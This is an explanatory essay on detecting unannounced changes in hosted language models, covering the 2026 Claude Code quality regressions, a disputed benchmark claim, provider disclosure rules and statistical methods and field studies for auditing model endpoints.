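### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model, which can read and edit files and run commands. The program sets the contents of each request, including the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the record of earlier work. In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the program. The changes also affected two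 related products. Developers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, and the models' weights had not changed.

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. In February, it had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default reasoning effort set to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog in the program explained the change, and Anthropic later added a startup notice and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Many users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic went back to high. It now calls the March decision the wrong trade-off.

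It's debatable whether this was a silent change. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pointed to the pop-up and an entry in its public changelog, while many users felt the company hadn't drawn attention to the change. Both can be true, since people click past pop-ups, and those who read a notice about an effort setting may not expect worse code. Nolan's article of 14 April still described the medium default as current, a week after the date Anthropic gives for reversing it, so the reversal seems to have been less visible than the original change.

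The second change was a bug in an update that Anthropic released on 26 March. When a user leaves a session idle for over an hour, Anthropic's servers no longer hold a processed copy of the conversation, and processing it again takes a lot of computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a returning user with 900,000 tokens of conversation would use a significant part of their allowance on one message. The update was meant to reduce this processing by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program kept deleting it at every turn until the session ended.

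If a developer asked Claude to restructure a program and returned an hour and a half later to continue, a bug caused each new request to keep only the latest block of reasoning. Claude still had access to the edits it had made but not to its reasons for them. If the developer sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a step, the bug deleted the reasoning for that step too. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains complaints about usage allowances running out too fast, because each deletion forced the servers to process the conversation again.

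Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally, and one of them hid it in most sessions that employees ran from the command line. The idle sessions that triggered the bug can be a large part of normal use. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had 11 of them open when the report came out and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. An audit that opens a fresh session for every query would never have triggered the bug.

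The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write at length, so the company told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

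This change arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model and found its answers worse could easily have blamed the model. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 could more easily have told the two causes apart, because they got the new instruction without the new model.

Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, but says it could hardly distinguish them at first from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' daily use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and the three changes affected different users at different times. The full explanation came 50 days after the first change.

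Meanwhile, some users had collected their own evidence. The best-known analysis, posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, was by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, it covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads a file, edits one or runs a command. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once, and that it needed more correction. Cherny replied that part of the analysis probably misread the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning, so a drop in the visible reasoning didn't necessarily mean the model was reasoning less.

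That objection doesn't apply to the counts of files read and edited, which come from recorded actions. But the logs came from ordinary work, which varied from week to week, and a repeated query audit would have kept the tasks the same. The dates only partly support InfoQ's claim that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes Anthropic found. Nolan dates the shift to late February and early March, so it would have begun slightly before the effort setting changed on 4 March and weeks before the bug. The analysis was also public before the length limit existed. The start of the shift better fits the introduction of "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. According to Cherny, this came with Opus 4.6 in early February. Anthropic's report doesn't list it among the causes, so Laurenzo may have found an effect of the lower effort setting, something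 the report doesn't cover, or some of each.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic says in its report that it never intentionally degrades its models. This fits the rest of the report only if "models" excludes the product around them, because Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse answers. It may well have lowered the effort to reduce waiting times, as it says. But lower effort also uses fewer tokens, so either motive would have led to the same change, and comparing outputs could not show which one Anthropic had.

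### A claim of decline that didn't hold up

In the same weeks, a widely shared claim that the same model had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened, turned out to have very little evidence behind it. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, had retested Opus 4.6 and announced a 98% increase in hallucinations, or made-up statements. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports that accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.3%, which took the model from second place to tenth.

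The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Results on the six tasks in both tests had barely changed. Most of the apparent decline came from adding 24 tasks on which the model did worse. The first score was also very imprecise. If the six tasks count equally, each is worth 16.7 points, more than the entire reported fall of 15. Calling the change a surge in hallucinations also made it sound larger. The error rate implied by these scores rose from 16.7% to 31.7%, an increase of about 90%, not 98%.

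BridgeMind's claim deserved the criticism, but six tasks are also far too few to show that nothing had changed. They would not reveal a quality loss as small as the 3% that Anthropic later measured.

The episode also shows that a popular complaint may have little to do with a real fault. Okoth's article appeared on 13 April, during the Claude Code affair, when users had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's later report confirmed that many of them had been right about Claude Code, but it does not support BridgeMind's comparison, because according to Anthropic's dates the first two faults were over by then and the third had not begun.

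### What providers tell users, and when

The table shows how long each confirmed change lasted and how many days passed between its start and the provider's full public explanation.

| Change | In effect | Days to full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 to 29 April 2025 | 8 |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 43 |
| Corrupted tokens in Claude's answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 23 |
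| Most likely token dropped | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | 23 |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 50 |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 28 |
| Length limit in Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 7 |

The dates are approximate. Anthropic's status page dates the start and end of one 2025 fault a day later than the full report does, and the fix for misrouting did not reach every platform until 18 September. But in each case the fault was over, or nearly over, by the time the provider explained it, so auditors needed to have saved faulty answers before then. Three of the seven changes lasted about a week or less, so weekly queries would have caught each of those once or twice at most.

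Asking for a fixed version of a model protects against only some of these changes. A developer who used a fixed version through Anthropic's API would have avoided all three Claude Code problems, but this precaution did not help in August 2025, when the faults were in Anthropic's servers. Anthropic did not mention any change to the weights in its two reports, so it may well have kept its promise of a constant underlying model throughout.

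After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether or not it considers them subtle, and to list known limitations with them. It has clearly announced at least one update since. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026), the company said it was updating GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats to give more focused and reliable answers, while the version behind its Work and Codex products would not change. The name has since referred to two different models, so an auditor who records only "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell later which one was tested.

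The announcement also does little to show whether the update improved the model, because it compares the updated model with an older product. It says that answers with a factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts. A user who wants to know whether the August version of Sol is more accurate than the July version has to test both, and the July version was already being phased out of ordinary chats by the time of the announcement.

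Anthropic's promises after April 2026 mostly concern its own testing. It said that more of its staff would use the public build, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and that it would release changes gradually if they might reduce quality. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It did not promise to tell users each time it edits the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for this, complaining that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one prompt and then changed the prompt. InfoQ also reports users' concern that Claude Code uses Haiku, a cheaper model, for some work more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in the detailed logs.

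Existing laws require some disclosure, but they fit these cases poorly. Under the European Union's 2019 Digital Content Directive, a company that changes an ongoing consumer service beyond what is needed to meet the contract must clearly inform the customer. If the change has more than a minor negative effect, the company must give notice in advance and let the customer cancel. A deliberate cut in a model's default effort might require advance notice, depending on how large the effect was, but a company can't give notice of a bug it hasn't found. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and businesses that build on the models, but not for users. California's 2025 law on frontier AI called for a public report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but a new line in a system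 prompt is probably far too small a change to count.

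## How can a model's outputs alone show that it has changed?

If a provider doesn't announce a change, an outside auditor has to find it in the model's answers. Comparing one old answer with one new answer proves very little, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways. So the auditor has to collect many answers from each period and test whether their distribution has shifted.

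### Why identical prompts get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because most services pick tokens partly at random. The probabilities come from scores called logits, which the model computes for every possible next token:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, with logits of 2 and 1. The server picks "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so servers take the token with the highest logit.

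Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Computing the logits involves adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order. Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changes in batch size as the main cause of the variation, since batch sizes change with the load on the server. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins.

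These rounding differences matter only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 token choices, first with one request at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. When they repeated the single-request run, no token changed.

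Even a rate this low can affect many long answers. If 0.4% of token choices flip, a 200-token answer has about a 55% chance of containing at least one flip ($1 - 0.996^{200}$), and the text after it may change because each token depends on the ones before it. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at the 103rd token.

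Providers could prevent this variation in outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models. Across 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. But such methods can halve the speed, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, so many providers probably won't use them.

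According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may get slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a `system_fingerprint` value with its answers to help developers track these differences. A new value is a good reason to look more closely, but an auditor who relies on it is trusting the provider to report its own changes.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

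The auditor starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, called the null hypothesis, and looks for evidence against it:

$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$ in the first period and $Q(y \mid x)$ in the second. The auditor sees only samples of answers from each period, and compares them with a two-sample test. The test reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic, and gives the probability that chance alone would make it at least that large.

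Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 times on a Monday to name a random number between 1 and 10, and 70 of the answers are "7". The next Monday, only 50 are. It is normal for one answer to be much more common than the rest. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models similar questions and found that the most common answer typically made up 71% of the total.

To see whether the gap of 20 could be due to chance, the auditor mixes all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and measures the gap again. Over thousands of repetitions, about 0.6% of the random gaps are at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is about 0.006. This method, called a permutation test, works because if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which answers are labeled "first Monday".

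The earlier and later answers also have to be collected under similar conditions. If all the earlier ones came from a busy hour and the later ones from a quiet hour, the test might detect the difference in server load rather than a change in the model. The auditor can reduce this risk by spreading each set of queries over the day.

A significant result means the answers to these prompts now come from a different distribution, whatever the cause. A result that isn't significant is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change may affect only other prompts, or the test may have too little power (the probability of detecting a change of a given size).

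### Comparing whole answers

A model may never write the same paragraph twice, so the auditor can't simply count how often each long answer appears. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measured how similar the answers were to one another. They lined up two answers and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If a model has changed, an old and a new answer should match at fewer positions than two old answers or two new ones do. Their statistic is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

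$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

Each $\bar{k}$ is the average share of matching positions between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose two old answers match at 40% of positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at 28%. The MMD is then $0.40 + 0.40 - 2 \times 0.28 = 0.24$. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

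This test needs only the text of the answers. In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, and compared the first 50 tokens of each answer. The median power was 77.4% against models with lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark, at a 5% false-positive rate. The test was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision, from 32 bits to 16. It detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 new examples.

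In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the researchers could run genuine copies for comparison. Eleven endpoints differed from the genuine model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the real Llama-3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

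These results show a difference from the published weights, but not a change over time. To find changes, the auditor can use the same test to compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and say they shared the results with no provider before publication.

Matching tokens by position can exaggerate trivial differences, since one extra token at the start shifts every later token. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect when they tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time, compared with 14% for the genuine model on other hardware.

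The same statistic also works for things other than text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to which tools a model selects for a task.

### Tracking log probabilities from one token

Estimating a probability by counting answers takes many queries. Some services directly return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. They usually return them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

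Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test that uses these numbers. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return and records the log probabilities. They still vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the auditor averages them over several requests in each period. The statistic is the average change across tokens:

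$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose the averages for two tokens go from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.54 and −1.10. The changes are 0.04 and 0.10, so $S$ is 0.07. If the averages normally vary by only 0.01, this is a clear change, although the first token's probability has fallen only from 61% to 58%. An auditor counting sampled answers would need several thousand from each period to detect that fall reliably.

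To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by training them a little further, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. They scored each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

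| Method | ROC AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its 77.4% power in the earlier simulations, because many of the alterations here were much smaller. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the model far less at each step.

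The main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) did. Providers can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

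Checking only the first token can also miss changes, such as a provider making answers shorter without affecting how they begin. Averaging can hide a fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's misrouting of about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025.

### Border inputs and low temperature

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that came close to this sensitivity without log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more possible next tokens are almost tied. The auditor sends these prompts at the lowest temperature available, where even a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

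If two tokens' logits differ by $g$ and no other token has a realistic chance, the probability of the first token is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens start out tied, each with a probability of 50%, and a small update raises $g$ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get two different answers now almost always gets the same one.

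Low temperature has the opposite effect on ordinary prompts. If the first token's logit is ahead by 5, the server will pick it virtually every time at a temperature of 0.001, both before and after the update. The researchers describe this contrast with a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens reduces to:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,(\Delta g)^2$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the change in the gap between the two tokens' logits. For tied tokens, $p(1-p)$ is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. For any other pair, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio falls to zero. At a temperature of 1, the multiplier on $(\Delta g)^2$ is 0.25 for tied tokens and 0.20 for tokens whose logits are 1 apart, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. At a temperature of 0.1, the multipliers are 25 and 0.0045.

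Border inputs are common, even though exact ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute this to the rounding of logits and variation between server runs. B3IT therefore uses the same variation that makes other comparisons harder, so if a provider switched to deterministic arithmetic, B3IT might report a change even though the weights were the same.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five of these prompts, and three new answers to each at every later check. The statistic is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new proportions of each answer. If a prompt used to get "A" and "B" equally often and the next three answers are all "A", the distance is $(0.5 +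 0.5)/2 = 0.5$.

If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses will be identical by chance one time in four, so a single prompt is weak evidence. If all five prompts split evenly, the chance that each gets three identical answers is 1 in 1,024.

In tests on altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an ROC AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. However, border inputs are specific to a model, so the auditor has to search for them for each model and may have to search again after a model changes.

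### Checking answers against a trusted copy

For an open-weight model, the auditor can compare the hosted version with a genuine copy run locally. In Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, the auditor sends each prompt once to the hosted model and 100 times to the local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to score all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are. Each token is ranked by the probability the copy assigns it at that point, with 1 for the most likely token, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

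Suppose the hosted model's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, with no ties. Its percentile is 0.37. If the hosted model is genuine, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the percentiles should therefore spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

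$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ percentiles, and $(i-0.5)/n$ is where it would lie if they were perfectly evenly spaced.

A dishonest provider would find this kind of audit hard to spot, because the prompts can be ordinary user questions and the hosted model gets each one only once. Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used a substitute model for anything from none to all of their requests, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute had hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 when it was a 4-bit version of the genuine model. For 8-bit versions it was only 0.05 to 0.13, compared with the test's 5% error rate, so a pass can't rule out a modest cut in precision. Outside auditors also can't use the test on closed models such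 as Claude, because they have no copy to run.

### Fingerprints from short answers and writing style

Other tests use a model's usual answers to simple questions as a fingerprint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They asked each model to choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. With 50 answers to each of five questions, they used a chi-squared test on each question to compare the hosted model's answers with stored ones from a trusted source, then combined the five p-values.

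For the four models examined most closely, this test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. But it could also flag a model that was still the same. Some minor changes often set off the test for three of the four models. The category of minor changes included neutral system prompts and slightly different temperatures. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the provider has substituted another model.

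Bruckner's check needs about 120 one-word answers. At the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, both error rates are 10.6%. With the full set of 40 prompts, they fall to 7.3%. That may be low enough for an occasional check, but it is far too high for hourly monitoring.

Tests can also use longer passages of ordinary text. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of two text samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In experiments with five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B, simple features were enough to tell models apart.

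Hidden reasoning makes several of these methods harder to use. B3IT failed on two endpoints because they hid the first tokens the model produced. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, and Miao and colleagues switched reasoning off or used its lowest setting. An audit run that way could miss a change that affects only how the model reasons.

### Half a million chances for a false alarm

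To find out how often hosted models change in practice, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses. Testing this often creates a serious problem with false alarms. Over 120 days, hourly tests on every endpoint would come to:

$$189 \times 24 \times 120 \approx 544{,}000$$

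If the researchers had followed every endpoint for the whole period, a 1% error rate per test would have produced about 5,400 false alarms even if no model ever changed. They followed some endpoints for only part of the period, so their monitoring totaled 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hours. At one test an hour, that would still mean about 3,750 false alarms.

The usual way to limit false alarms across many tests is to set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 544,000 tests, a result would count as a change only if its p-value were below about 1 in 11 million. A permutation test would need at least 11 million shuffles to produce a p-value that small, every hour for every endpoint.

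Chauvin and colleagues instead set a threshold on the statistic $S$ itself. Each hour, they calculated $S$ by comparing two neighbouring windows of 24 readings. They raised an alarm only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its mean, using a running mean and standard deviation over 100 values. For example, if an endpoint's $S$ had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would have to reach 1.6 to raise an alarm. On a very steady endpoint with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005, 12 standard deviations above the mean would be only 0.08, so $S$ would still have to exceed 1.0.

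This rule is a sensible precaution, but it can't guarantee few false alarms. Each window covers a full day, so the effects of busy and quiet hours should largely cancel out. The running mean and standard deviation also allow for endpoints that are always noisy. If $S$ followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the mean would essentially never occur by chance. But if we don't know the distribution's shape, we can say only that the probability is at most 1 in 145, which is hardly better than a 1% error rate.

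It also makes the test much less sensitive. An $S$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the returned tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, far more than the smallest changes the method detected in the laboratory. A two-hour fault affects only two of the 24 readings in a window, so it could easily go unnoticed. The field study may therefore have missed many real changes.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours. It represents the first token of each answer as a list of numbers, measures how far these lists have moved from a baseline, and obtains a p-value from a permutation test. It then combines the p-values over time using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed.

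One simple way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.64 gives about 0.6. The auditor multiplies the e-values as they arrive. If nothing has changed, the running product has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring continues. With the alarm set at 100, three p-values of 0.01 in a row would trigger it, since $5^3 = 125$.

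For 189 endpoints, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 3,800 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. This calculation also requires each p-value to be reliable whatever the earlier ones were. That requirement can fail when every comparison uses the same baseline, because an unusual baseline can make all the later answers look different.

In controlled experiments, Stability Monitor raised no false alarms and detected most changes at the next check, including a new model version and a cut in precision from 16 bits to 8. But it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

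An auditor can also use a cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, 544,000 initial tests would lead to about 54 false alarms after the second test. The second test must use new answers, since unusual answers that caused one false alarm would probably cause another.

### What monitoring of live services found

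The hourly monitoring produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
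| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the researchers monitored more of them. If Azure, xAI and OpenAI served only closed models in this sample, closed models had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years and open-weight models had 34 in 31.5, a rate about four times as high. Companies that host an open-weight model can each choose their own precision, software and hardware.

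The zero for OpenAI comes from fairly little monitoring, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint-year. The monitoring also covered OpenAI's models for developers, not ChatGPT.

Some of the suspected changes may have been trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the service probably made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens. Two of the changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions of the same models, so the number of separate events may be closer to 35.

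In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about the suspected changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That makes it more plausible that the alarms on its endpoints were real, but the causes of all 37 alarms remain unconfirmed. Without a record of the true changes, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the study missed.

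One change in B3IT's live results has a public explanation. Its developers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule would have excluded any change that a provider reversed within four days.

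Eight endpoints met this standard. One change matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. B3IT had therefore detected a real change, but not a silent one. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues speculate that those two companies may have done something similar. The remaining five changes have no explanation.

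Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. B3IT may have detected smaller changes or raised more false alarms. The endpoints also differed, since the researchers had favoured cheap ones, which may change more often.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, though Parasail may have been running the same weights on the new machines.

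Leshin and colleagues also found that stability can vary greatly between providers of the same model when they monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. Stability Monitor detected no changes on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but flagged DeepInfra's endpoint at almost every check. They warn that a provider may spread requests across different kinds of machine, which can make an endpoint look unstable all the time. When nearly every check raises an alarm, an auditor can't use any single alarm to date an update.

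## When does a detected change mean a change in quality?

Many of the tests in the previous section, such as the log-probability test of Chauvin and colleagues, can detect differences too small for any user to notice. A positive result shows that the outputs have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. To judge quality, the auditor has to score the answers. In 2023, two groups of researchers reached very different conclusions about GPT-4, largely because they scored its answers differently.

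### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI was still serving both snapshots of each model, so the researchers knew exactly which versions they were comparing. These are GPT-4's results in the revised paper:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
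| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that works once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions answered through search software | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its score on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

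The first version of the paper showed a much larger drop in accuracy on primes. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to 2.4%. Many users already believed that ChatGPT was getting worse, and they took this as proof.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They considered all four snapshots equally bad at the task.

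Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the table shows the scores on the expanded set. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite when only half were, so its score of 51.1% is about what any model would get by giving the same answer every time.

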